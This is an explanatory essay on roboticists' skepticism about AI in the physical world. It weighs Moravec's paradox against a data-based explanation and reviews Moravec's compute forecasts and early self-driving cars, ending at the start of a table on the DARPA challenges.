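# Roboticists' skepticism about AI in the physical world: arguments, track record and relevance to AI timelines

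## The question, the people and the terms

A roboticist is someone who designs, builds, programs or deploys robots, at a university or a company. Many roboticists think machines will take much longer to master ordinary physical work, such as cooking, cleaning, nursing and repairs, than the leaders of AI companies expect. Some extend that caution to AI as a whole.

Forecasts for humanoids, robots with the body plan of a person, differ widely. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. When asked in January 2026 how long humanoids would take to match human-level ability, he answered "This year", TechSpot (2026) reported. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was more cautious.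 In 2025 he expected a breakthrough moment in robotics "in the next couple of years", according to ICAI's *Humanoid Robots and AGI*. Rodney Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s, at universities and in companies whose products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He wrote in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with "even minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. Dexterity means skilled handling of varied objects, including adjusting them within the hand.

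As of December 2026, AI is far better at computer work than at physical work. Purely cognitive AI, whose work can be done entirely through a computer, solves open research problems in mathematics and finishes programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Physical AI, which senses and acts in the material world through a robot or vehicle, has no comparable record. Physical AI was a prominent theme at the CES trade show in January 2026, where one humanoid gave the crowd a preprogrammed wave, according to Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026). Newman (2026) observed in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that there is still no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that most people can try for themselves. Millions of single-purpose robots work in factories, and consumers buy tens of millions more a year to vacuum rugs or mow lawns. Humanoids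 are much rarer, with roughly 15,000 shipped in 2025, nearly 90% of them made by Chinese firms, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a press digest that summarised an MIT Technology Review article.

### Three claims that people run together

The forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different things. One claim is that a robot can do a task in a laboratory. The evidence for this is a demonstration, where the robot does the task at least once under conditions its makers chose. Another claim is that a robot can do the task dependably for customers. The evidence for this is deployment, meaning regular use by people who count the failures and lose money from them. A third claim is that robots change the economy, for instance by taking over a large share of manual jobs.

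In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks gave separate time scales for three stages of a technology's development and for the hype around it. A new research idea, he wrote, takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A well-engineered product typically takes twenty years or more to reach mass adoption, even if it is software, which costs nothing to copy, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy has taken over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale, as with electrification and container shipping. Hype moves much faster than these stages, and he thinks it leads people to jump from a research result straight to a transformed economy.

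Brooks's own experience of self-driving cars illustrates the intervals. He heard a talk about one driving near Munich in 1987, first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012, and wrote in 2026 that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars.

Brooks picked his cases, so they show that slow adoption is common but not how long it has to take. One reader of the essay suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, perhaps ten years now compared with fifty for the car. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people had made it about every technology on his list. It is reasonable to start by assuming that this time is no different, but that assumption is little evidence about robots in particular.

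Some of the forecasts are compatible if we separate the three claims. Hassabis and Brooks could both be right, because Hassabis's breakthrough could be a laboratory result, while Brooks's ten years concern profitable deployment. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, contradicts Brooks. In an interview with Chinese state television, discussed in *通用人形机器人，未来3年没戏？* (科技狐, 2026), Musk predicted at least a billion humanoids within ten years and ten billion within fifteen. A billion humanoids could hardly exist by 2036 unless someone had learned to deploy them profitably well before then.

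The wording of a prediction also matters. The American company Agility Robotics rents out a humanoid called Digit that moves heavy containers in warehouses. According to the design firm ZURB, the company points to more than $300 million in booked revenue and roughly 1,000 robots on monthly rental to customers such as Amazon and Toyota. Whether that already refutes Brooks depends on whether the business makes a profit and whether lifting a plastic tote counts as minimal dexterity. Brooks thinks there will be plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but with wheels for feet and often a two-fingered gripper or a suction cup for a hand.

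### How a robot works

A robot senses, decides and acts in a loop, and each action changes what it senses next. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where a humanoid hands cups of coffee to frail residents. A robot doing the same job in a private kitchen would use cameras to find the cup on the counter and sensors in its joints to track its arm. Its software uses these readings to choose a small movement, and the motors carry it out. The loop repeats many times a second. If the cup starts to slip, the robot must detect the slip and correct its grip within the next few turns of the loop.

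Gripping the cup, lifting it level and turning the handle towards the person are all manipulation: moving and changing objects by contact, usually with an arm and a gripper or hand. Manipulation demands more of the loop than many acrobatic feats do. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robot-learning company Skild AI, illustrated this with a video of his own company's robot skipping down a sidewalk, saying that it was not interacting with anything except the ground. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a person who picks up a bottle or climbs stairs uses vision to "continuously correct" each movement.

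A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. In symbols, *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the current sensor readings, *a* is the next action and π is the policy. Engineers can write the policy themselves from explicit models of geometry and physics, which is called classical control, or they can train a neural network to act as the policy, as the robot-learning companies do.

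Now suppose the robot cannot get the cup out of a crowded cupboard. A person in another building could put on a headset and move the robot's arms directly. This is called teleoperation, and the person does the policy's job while it lasts. The person could also provide remote assistance by looking through the robot's cameras and sending an instruction such as "take the blue cup instead", leaving the robot to work out its own movements. Driverless taxis also rely on remote staff. Brooks wrote in 2025 that people monitored the cars and occasionally sent them control inputs.

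A viewer who cannot tell teleoperation from autonomy will misjudge a video, because teleoperation shows what a robot's motors and hands can do but not how well the robot controls itself. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review reported that demonstrations often obscure the human operator and that Neo, a $20,000 home robot from 1X, still needs one for most tasks. Companies also record the operator's movements and train policies on them, so a robot that needs much human control today may be collecting the data that will reduce that need.

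### Who expects what, and what they stand to gain

Being a roboticist does not commit anyone to a view on timelines, and roboticists disagree among themselves. Much depends on where they work.

**Academic researchers.** Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin described a "huge inflection" in capabilities during a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November. Humanoids at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, fall down less than they used to, and teams can run them without people following behind. But Biswas said no when asked whether the human shape is the most effective for getting tasks done. He said the case for it assumes that humanoids work, and today "that is absolutely not the case". Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol, on the same panel, preferred robots built for particular tasks, with several kinds working together to match what a person can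 do.

Academics have careers and research money at stake, and excitement about humanoids helps with both. Hauert said humanoids are boosting the field, and RoboCup, which Biswas helps plan, will hold only humanoid soccer from 2028. Doubt about the companies can also serve academic interests. Brooks, a former MIT researcher, tends to think the large technology firms and their investors would reach their goals sooner if they spent a fifth as much and gave all of it to universities.

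**Founders of robot-learning companies.** These firms train large neural networks to serve as policies for many tasks, and often for many kinds of robot. Pathak is one of these founders. At a conference in December 2025 he appeared with Stephanie Zhan of the investment firm Sequoia. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*, reported the executives' argument that backflips are a misleading sign of progress and that the real advance is robots learning to "think". Pathak therefore agrees with the skeptics about where the difficulty lies, but he expects learning to overcome it.

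His competitors at Physical Intelligence offered some evidence for that in April 2026 with results for a model called π0.7. The model cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, although its training data contained only two episodes with one, neither of which involved cooking, according to Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes*. MIT Technology Review's account was more reserved. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of it, the robot "nearly loaded" the potato, and the small amount of relevant data may explain the result. The company is valued at $11 billion, which gives its founders a financial interest in the more favorable account.

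**Engineers of deployed systems.** Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics estimated in October 2026 that robots will need another ten years before they do useful work in homes. He also disagrees with roboticists who think more training data will close the gap. Two staff members at Boston Dynamics, which has built legged robots for decades, are no more confident about the home. Scott Kuindersma calls home robots "a very high uncertainty prediction", and Marc Theermann, the chief strategy officer, is not sure the company even believes in humanoids in the home in the foreseeable future (Longreads, 2025).

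These engineers are worth listening to because they see what happens to robots after the sale, but they also have a commercial interest in the question. Agility plans a stock market listing that would value it at around $2.5 billion, based on its warehouse work. A long wait for household robots wouldn't hurt that plan, and may even steer investors towards robots that companies already rent out. Brooks has a similar interest and says so. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he has pitched to investors who asked why anyone would bother with wheels when humanoids would take over most human jobs in two years.

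Musk is the most prominent of the **executives who sell robots but are not roboticists**. On an earnings call in October 2026, he said that Tesla would begin delivering its Optimus humanoid to outside customers around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Before then, Tesla has to improve the robot's hands, AI and durability, so that it doesn't wear out after a month of use. Skeptics might raise the same problems, and Musk's prediction of a billion humanoids within ten years is harder to reconcile with them.

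Brett Adcock, the founder of Figure, also sells humanoids. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes the company's latest system as able to apply learned skills in unfamiliar homes. Customers have yet to test that claim at any scale.

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that such companies train their robots on, so it profits whichever of them wins the race. One of his forecasts has already slipped. Goldman (2026), in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*, pointed out that Huang described that moment as around the corner in January 2025 and as "nearly here" a year later. Huang's other prediction, human-level humanoids in 2026, has less than a month left, and Biswas's verdict in November suggests that it will fail.

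Some people who don't build robots are skeptical too. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, said at Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. Nearly everyone quoted here expects the most from the kind of robot they work on, so commercial interest is a poor guide to who is right.

### Two explanations to test

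There are two possible explanations for why roboticists expect less of robots than outsiders do. The first is that roboticists have watched machines succeed in the laboratory and then fail on a different floor, with a different cup or after a month of wear. Outsiders miss this because little of it appears in videos. The second is that the field was late to adopt methods that now work, so roboticists who formed their expectations when classical control was the main tool may underrate what trained neural networks can do.

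Brooks's own writing gives some support to both. He admits that the success of learned systems in speech, images and language was "head spinning for most researchers, including me". In his most recent essay, *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), he credits neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with "tremendous success after success". He then compares them to steam power, which transformed the world for some two hundred years but was the wrong technology for aircraft. He argues that current methods may reach a similar limit, and that nobody knows when.

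The two explanations imply different track records. If roboticists have identified a real obstacle, robots should keep impressing people in laboratories and disappointing customers, even as learning methods improve. If the field was just late, roboticists should have forecast slower progress than occurred, especially where learning replaced older techniques. Both explanations could be true of different parts of the same robot. Biswas points out that most modern humanoids walk with learned controllers, where they once required classical control. But a Tesla engineer still names the hand among the hardest parts of Optimus to build.

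## Moravec's paradox and the objections to it

People who expect slow progress in robotics often appeal to Moravec's paradox, an observation by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in "perception and mobility". People often shorten this to the slogan that whatever is hard for humans is easy for machines and vice versa, which is a much broader claim than Moravec's.

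Moravec's paradox came from laboratory experience. By 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to such computers in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec estimated that an average computer around 1990 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

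Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, had reached a similar view by building one of these robots. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he described a machine that stacked children's blocks. He and his colleague Seymour Papert needed several years, many students and hundreds of small programs to make it work. The robot had to learn not to take blocks from the tower it was building, something no adult would consider a problem. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best", Minsky concluded. His remark explains why the difficulty surprised researchers, since people notice the effort of doing long division but not of picking up a cup.

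### Polanyi's paradox and the AI effect

Moravec's paradox, which is about which abilities are hard to build, is easy to confuse with Polanyi's paradox, which is about what people can explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we know more than we can tell, and the economist David Autor later named the paradox after him. According to IEET, a technology think tank, Autor used it to argue that people will keep some advantages over machines for the foreseeable future. Someone who recognises a friend's face cannot state the rule for doing so, and a programmer therefore cannot write the rule down. A doctor's hunch is just as hard to put into words, even though it involves no skilled movement.

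Machine learning has weakened Polanyi's paradox as a guide to the future, because a neural network can learn a rule from examples even when nobody can state it. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computerisation would depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that later methods overturned this prediction.

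The AI effect is people's tendency to stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess was considered a test of intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, after which critics attributed the win to brute force. This tendency could exist even if every task were equally hard to automate.

### The evolutionary argument

Moravec explained his paradox by natural selection. His argument has four steps:

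1. Perception and movement are old. Our ancestors have depended on them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.
2. Natural selection has had time to optimise old skills, so people are extremely good at them.
3. Highly optimised skills are hard to engineer.
4. Abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly, so a machine can match them more easily.

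*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) restates the idea that tasks come naturally to people because survival required them, even though the tasks may not be simple. People are just bad at chess, and playing it far better than they do is not computationally difficult.

One objection is that it is unclear how to date a skill. Loading a dishwasher is a recent task, so Moravec's defenders can call it old only in the sense that it draws on old abilities such as seeing and grasping. But mathematics may draw on old abilities too. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a version of this objection in his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec had accepted that reasoning works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. Narayanan went further and speculated that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning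 that a machine could learn without the rest. Language models have made that less plausible, at least for mathematics, since they now solve research problems without having a body, although they learned from text written by people who had one.

Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that evolution optimises an old skill only if the skill also mattered for survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil attributes this to weak selection, because animals gained little from communicating well while others of their species did it badly. Even strong selection may find the best available design early, in which case more time brings no further improvement.

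Erdil also gave a reason to doubt that evolution stored the skills themselves. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which amount to less than a gigabyte. The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to specify an adult's visual or motor system connection by connection. It can supply the brain's layout, its method of learning and some instincts, but the child has to learn the rest. Moravec's description of "a billion years of experience" encoded in the brain thus cannot be literally right. One reader of Erdil's essay further concluded that walking and grasping seem easy only because adults have forgotten the years they spent learning them.

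This changes the argument but does not refute it. Evolution could still have produced a brain that learns movement from very little practice. A robot would then need either an equally good way of learning or much more practice.

Skills that evolution has optimised are hard to reverse-engineer, but an engineer can match the result without copying the method. Neural networks learned to recognise objects before anyone fully understood how the brain does it. Another possible reason for the difficulty was a lack of computing power, which Moravec stressed. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. Erdil's estimate is higher, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶, and a single Nvidia H100 chip now falls in that range. Robots still cannot do the housework, so the main obstacle must be something else, whether the learning methods, the data or the robot's body.

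**Are recent skills easy?** If people do a task badly, that shows only that the human standard is low. People did not evolve to predict stock prices, and machines have not mastered that either. Moravec's evidence also came from closed domains with complete rules. A chess position fits into about 32 bytes, and every move has an exact result. He praised STRIPS, a 1970s program that planned how to stack blocks. Narayanan pointed out that such programs quickly go wrong outside their narrow domains, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense.

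Moravec himself grouped common sense with perception and movement as things computers did very badly. He complained in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. His claim that reasoning is easy for computers therefore covered only reasoning that doesn't require common sense.

### Has anyone tested it?

Narayanan's main complaint about Moravec's paradox is that nobody has tested it. A proper test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plot one rating against the other. The result would depend heavily on which tasks were chosen.

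Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of four kinds: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for machines. But if we look only at the 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the paradox appears to hold without exception.

Narayanan thinks AI researchers do something like this without noticing. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, because programmers routinely handle thousands of them. They also tend to avoid tasks that look hopeless for both, such as picking hit songs. That leaves tasks like soccer, which people can do and machines so far cannot, and web search, where machines are extremely useful. He concludes that the paradox describes what the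 AI community finds worth working on.

The criticism is decisive against the general slogan but weaker against what Moravec wrote in 1988, which compared a few named abilities and made no claim about tasks in general. Seeing, walking and handling objects are also worth a great deal of money, so roboticists have good reason to care about them whether or not the pattern holds for other tasks. But anyone who uses the paradox to predict how hard a new task will be for AI is relying on the general claim, which has no evidence behind it.

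Erdil proposed a way to make Moravec's paradox measurable. If natural selection has heavily optimised a skill, people should all be about equally good at it. A wide gap between the average person and the best, after equal training, would then be a sign that AI will take over the task early. One reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast. Another defended the idea by comparing marathons with chess. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary person could walk it in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. A chess beginner given 4.5 times as much thinking time as a top player would still lose.

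*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's theory to the American labour market. Three language models rated about 19,000 work tasks on four factors: how much human performance varies, how much data exists, how much the task relies on tacit knowledge, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. The index ranked management and scientific jobs as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Tacit knowledge scores moved in the opposite direction from the other three factors and rose with wages, which is a reason to distinguish Polanyi's paradox from Moravec's.

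Schaal called the results consistent with the evolutionary explanation, but that was almost guaranteed, because the models judged how well each task fitted the theory and nobody measured whether AI could do the tasks. The index is therefore not the test Narayanan asked for, though it is useful as a list of what the theory implies for particular jobs.

Narayanan also objects that the paradox has no predictive power. His best example is computer vision, which people used to cite as a typical case of something easy for humans and hard for machines. They stopped citing it after deep learning brought a breakthrough in object recognition around 2012 and 2013. The AI effect is similar, except that here the changing list of examples protects the paradox from counterexamples.

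Narayanan added that the main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, but that Moravec did not know it yet. Moravec did know about neural networks and was unimpressed. In 1991 he listed them with expert systems and fuzzy logic among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s. He wrote that each had produced simple showcase demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems. He was right about the neural networks of the time, and his experience with robots had taught him to expect such failures, but it also led him to dismiss the method that eventually worked.

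### The rival explanation: data

A simpler explanation for why chatbots arrived before household robots is that more training data was available for them. People had already put an enormous amount of text online, and AI companies could train on it. Hardly anyone has recorded in detail what hands do. A video of someone folding a shirt shows roughly where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what they feel. Robot companies have to make recordings that include this themselves, and a later section covers how far short they are.

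For some tasks, a computer can produce its own data. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results, and a program that proves theorems can use a proof checker in the same way. Narayanan suggested that such automatic checking, more than anything in biology, may determine how good AI gets at a kind of reasoning. Such checking is rarely available for physical work. A robot that practises with real glasses breaks some of them, has to carry out each attempt in real time, and needs someone to set up the next one.

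*RoboWits* (2026), a test of robot tasks, gives a little evidence that what robots mainly lack is good control. Three people attempted 60 of the tasks by teleoperating a robot in simulation, with a limit of two minutes per try, to check that the tasks were solvable. They solved all 60, so the simulated body was good enough when a person controlled it instead of the policy. Simulated fingers do not wear out, however, so a real hand might not have been good enough.

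Both explanations account for the present gap between AI's performance on computer tasks and on physical tasks, so the gap is not evidence for one over the other. But they imply different results as robot data grows. If data matters more, robots should improve with more recordings of objects being handled, much as language models improved with more text, and each new task should need fewer examples than the last. If the brain's inherited advantage matters more, robots with plenty of data should still need far more practice than a child and should keep making mistakes that no child makes.

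Erdil combines the two views. He thinks the brain has better algorithms for perception and movement, but that enough data would let robots catch up despite their worse algorithms, though this would take a very large number of recordings. The data explanation would predict results like Physical Intelligence's air-fryer demonstration, which had only two relevant training episodes, but a single disputed demonstration is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from.

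### Six hard cases

The table gives a rough comparison of two predictions for when machines should have gained each of six abilities, one based on the ability's evolutionary age and the other on training data.

| Ability | If evolutionary age decides | If training data decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Late | Early, from labelled photographs | Breakthrough in 2012–13 |
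| Speech recognition | Unclear, since hearing is old and speech is recent | Early, from transcribed recordings | Now routine engineering |
| Legged walking | Very late | Early, from practice in simulation | Most modern humanoids walk with learned controllers |
| Commonsense conversation | Late, since Moravec grouped common sense with perception | Early, from text | Chatbots do it well |
| Research mathematics | Early | Late from text alone, earlier with proof checkers | AI solves open problems |
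| Folding laundry | Late | Late, until someone records enough of it | Demonstrations, but no dependable home robot |

The data column has the benefit of hindsight, because nobody wrote those predictions down in 1988. It still fits better.

Image recognition provides evidence both for and against the paradox. Erdil noted that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not mark out the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Moravec would have expected this delay of some sixty years. But machines learned to recognise objects years before they could hold a fluent conversation or do research mathematics, which are much newer human skills. A defender of the paradox can reply that naming objects is a small part of seeing, and that a robot also has to judge what is heavy, what is fragile and what is about to slip. That is true, but the reply narrows the original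 claim after the result was already known.

Walking is a more serious problem for the evolutionary argument. Animals walked long before any of them had human hands, so by this argument walking should be harder to engineer than manipulation, but it has turned out to be easier. The data explanation accounts for this well. A walking robot touches little except the ground, which engineers can simulate well enough to train a control policy for the equivalent of years. Manipulation can involve materials such as cloth, which bend in far more ways than a floor and are harder to simulate.

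Moravec was most clearly wrong about common sense. In 1991 he wrote that AI programs showed "no shred" of it, and he expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems by giving machines the abilities of animals step by step. Language models instead learned a great deal of common sense from text. This agrees with *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), which argues that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition. The paper adds that a machine could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body, although having one makes the learning much more tractable.

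Mathematics is the best evidence for the paradox. In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that if the paradox were true, AI would, for example, automate scientific research before it could fold clothes. He clearly doubted this, and wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". In mathematics, at least, progress has followed the order he doubted. His own suggestion about automatic checking helps explain why, since a computer can check a proof but cannot check a legal argument in the same way.

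In December 2024, Erdil used the paradox to forecast that AI would take over mathematics, the reasoning parts of research, software engineering and digital art relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. Two years on, the order looks right for mathematics and software. But language models were already improving quickly at both when he wrote, and he based the forecast on the supply of data as well as on evolution. The forecast's success therefore supports the order but doesn't show whether evolution or the supply of data explains it.

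Laundry is not yet evidence for either explanation, because both imply that robots would learn to do it late. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations, but home robots such as Neo still rely heavily on human operators. If robots still can't do laundry after companies have collected far more recordings of skilled handling, the evolutionary argument will look much stronger than it does now.

The paradox predicts the order in which machines will gain abilities but not the dates, so it cannot by itself justify a long timeline. Moravec did not use it to argue for one, and he expected faster computers to close the gap within about fifty years.

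## Early forecasts of humanlike machines and the DARPA challenges

Moravec based his expectation on a calculation, and others in the field had made much bolder forecasts. In the 1950s, experts thought robots would be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. When Moravec began his research in the early 1970s, colleagues considered him a pessimist. His doctoral adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theory was missing. In 1974, Moravec first estimated that a machine would need a trillion operations per second, a million times what AI researchers had. Moravec (2004) writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that others saw this estimate as "horribly pessimistic", but he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the computer in about ten years.

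He stayed optimistic for decades. In 1995 he told Wired that by 2040 there would be "no job people can do better than robots", according to Elon University's archive of predictions.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. His estimate has three steps:

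1. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

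In one line:

10⁶ patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec then asked when this much computing would cost $1,000, since a humanlike robot makes economic sense only if it is cheaper than a person. Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so they had to become about a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. At those rates, twenty doublings would take 40, 30 or 20 years and end between 2017 and 2037, and Moravec settled on the 2020s.

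Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the agreement is weak evidence.

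Moravec's estimate for the brain also rose, from 10¹² in 1974 to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons. It became 10¹⁴ when he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. Because the forecast relies on an exponential trend, this hundredfold increase shifts it by fewer than seven doublings, or only seven to thirteen years at the historical rates.

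Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, blamed the field's many disappointments on a lack of computing power. Computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but research groups had less money to spend on each one, so the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec called this "the long stall" and compared 1 MIPS to the brainpower of an insect. On this view, thirty years of failure showed only what computers with that little power could not do. When faster machines arrived in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars.

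### Lizards, mice, monkeys and people

In his 1999 Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described four generations of "universal robots", each with the computing power of a particular kind of animal.

| Likened to | Computing power | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Run programs for almost any simple chore, but cope badly with surprises |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Improve with practice, guided by reward and punishment signals |
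| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse in simulation and learn skills by imitation |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | Reason abstractly and generalise |

Hans Moravec expected robots with the intelligence of a lizard by 2010 and of a human by 2040. The lizard-level robots would be as big as people and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

In 1991 Moravec wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible. Computers for robotics went from about 1 MIPS in 1990 to nearly 1,000 in 1999, almost exactly as he predicted, but by then he was expecting the robots in 2010. In *Robots*, a timetable from 2000, he put them at 2020, twenty years away. By 2009 a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS, twice what he thought a reptile-like robot needed, according to a passage that Grace (2015) quotes. No robot could then do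 the chores he expected of one, and as of December 2026 none does them dependably.

Moravec's forecasts for simpler machines were more accurate. He thought 1,000 MIPS, which he compared to a guppy, would be enough to guide vehicles through unfamiliar factories and warehouses. In 2003 he co-founded a company, Seegrid, to build such vehicles, and by 2004 it was using about that much computing power. In the timetable from 2000, he also predicted that by 2010 a robot vacuum cleaner would map the home and empty its own dustbin. Vacuums that made maps went on sale around then, but in 2026, aged 77, Moravec told an interviewer that his latest Roborock was the first to meet the hopes he had in the 1980s, according to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026).

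The capabilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec predicted. Roboticists now routinely train robots through reward, practice in simulation and imitation, which he expected only in his mouse-like and monkey-like generations. Machines without bodies can already reason abstractly, which he expected last, but robots still cannot do the simple chores he expected from the first generation.

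### Which premise failed

The forecast needed the brain estimate to be about right, computers to keep getting cheaper, and skill to follow from computing power.

The hardware trend held up well. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2025 performs roughly 50 trillion standard arithmetic operations per second, and several times as many in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. These operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, because the card applies each operation to many numbers at once, but his forecast from 27 years earlier was within a small factor of the truth. The essayist Gwern writes of Moravec's "vindication" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*.

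The brain estimate is harder to judge. Moravec wanted to know how much computing an efficient program would need to do the same job as a large group of neurons, without simulating each one. For the retina, such programs existed and he could count their instructions. For the rest of the brain, he had to assume that someone would write programs that were about as efficient. An error in the estimate might explain why robots do not match people. It is a poor explanation for why they do not match lizards, which would take 20,000 times less computing, because the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands.

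Moravec's forecast also depended on computing power leading to skill. He said in 1999 that the evidence against this would be "specific animal or human skills that elude implementation in robots" even when computers could match the whole brain. Handling everyday objects now looks like such a skill. He thought a failure of this kind would mean that brains had some fundamental ability that computers lacked. He gave little weight to a less mysterious possible explanation, a lack of training data.

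Moravec partly foresaw how robots would learn. In the 1998 paper he expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, to process training examples and copy the results into every robot. But he pictured learning as a way to tune programs that engineers had designed, and his own laboratory planned to adjust hundreds of parameters, compared with billions in a modern network. He dismissed neural networks, which Geoffrey Hinton was working on in the 1980s on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. 虎嗅网 reports that the networks' success surprised Moravec, but that he thinks AI as a whole is roughly on schedule.

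He also assumed that the robot's body was a solved problem, writing in 1999 that arms "adequate for manual work already exist". Tesla's trouble with the Optimus hand suggests that this assumption was wrong.

Computing power did produce skill where there was plenty of text to learn from, at about the time Moravec expected. Anyone who dismissed his whole argument because robots with lizard-level intelligence came later than he forecast would have been badly surprised by language models. His record is therefore a reason to distrust robotics timelines based on computing power, but a much weaker reason to distrust such timelines for purely cognitive AI.

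### Driving on freeways, in deserts and on an air base

Roboticists had their most convincing early successes with cars. By 1987, Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had a van driving itself at about 60 miles per hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. In 1995 his team's Mercedes traveled from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic, controlling itself for about 95% of the way and at times going faster than 100 miles per hour.

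That same year Navlab 5, a car from Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States. Its computer only steered, and the researchers worked the pedals. But Moravec wrote that the car drove itself more than 95% of the time, using a 25-MIPS laptop, and counted it among his reasons for optimism.

People had to intervene in Dickmanns's car about once every six miles on average, so it could not be left to drive unsupervised. The 95% figure makes both cars sound closer to finished than they were.

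DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then organised contests in which nobody could sit in the car and help.

| Contest | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
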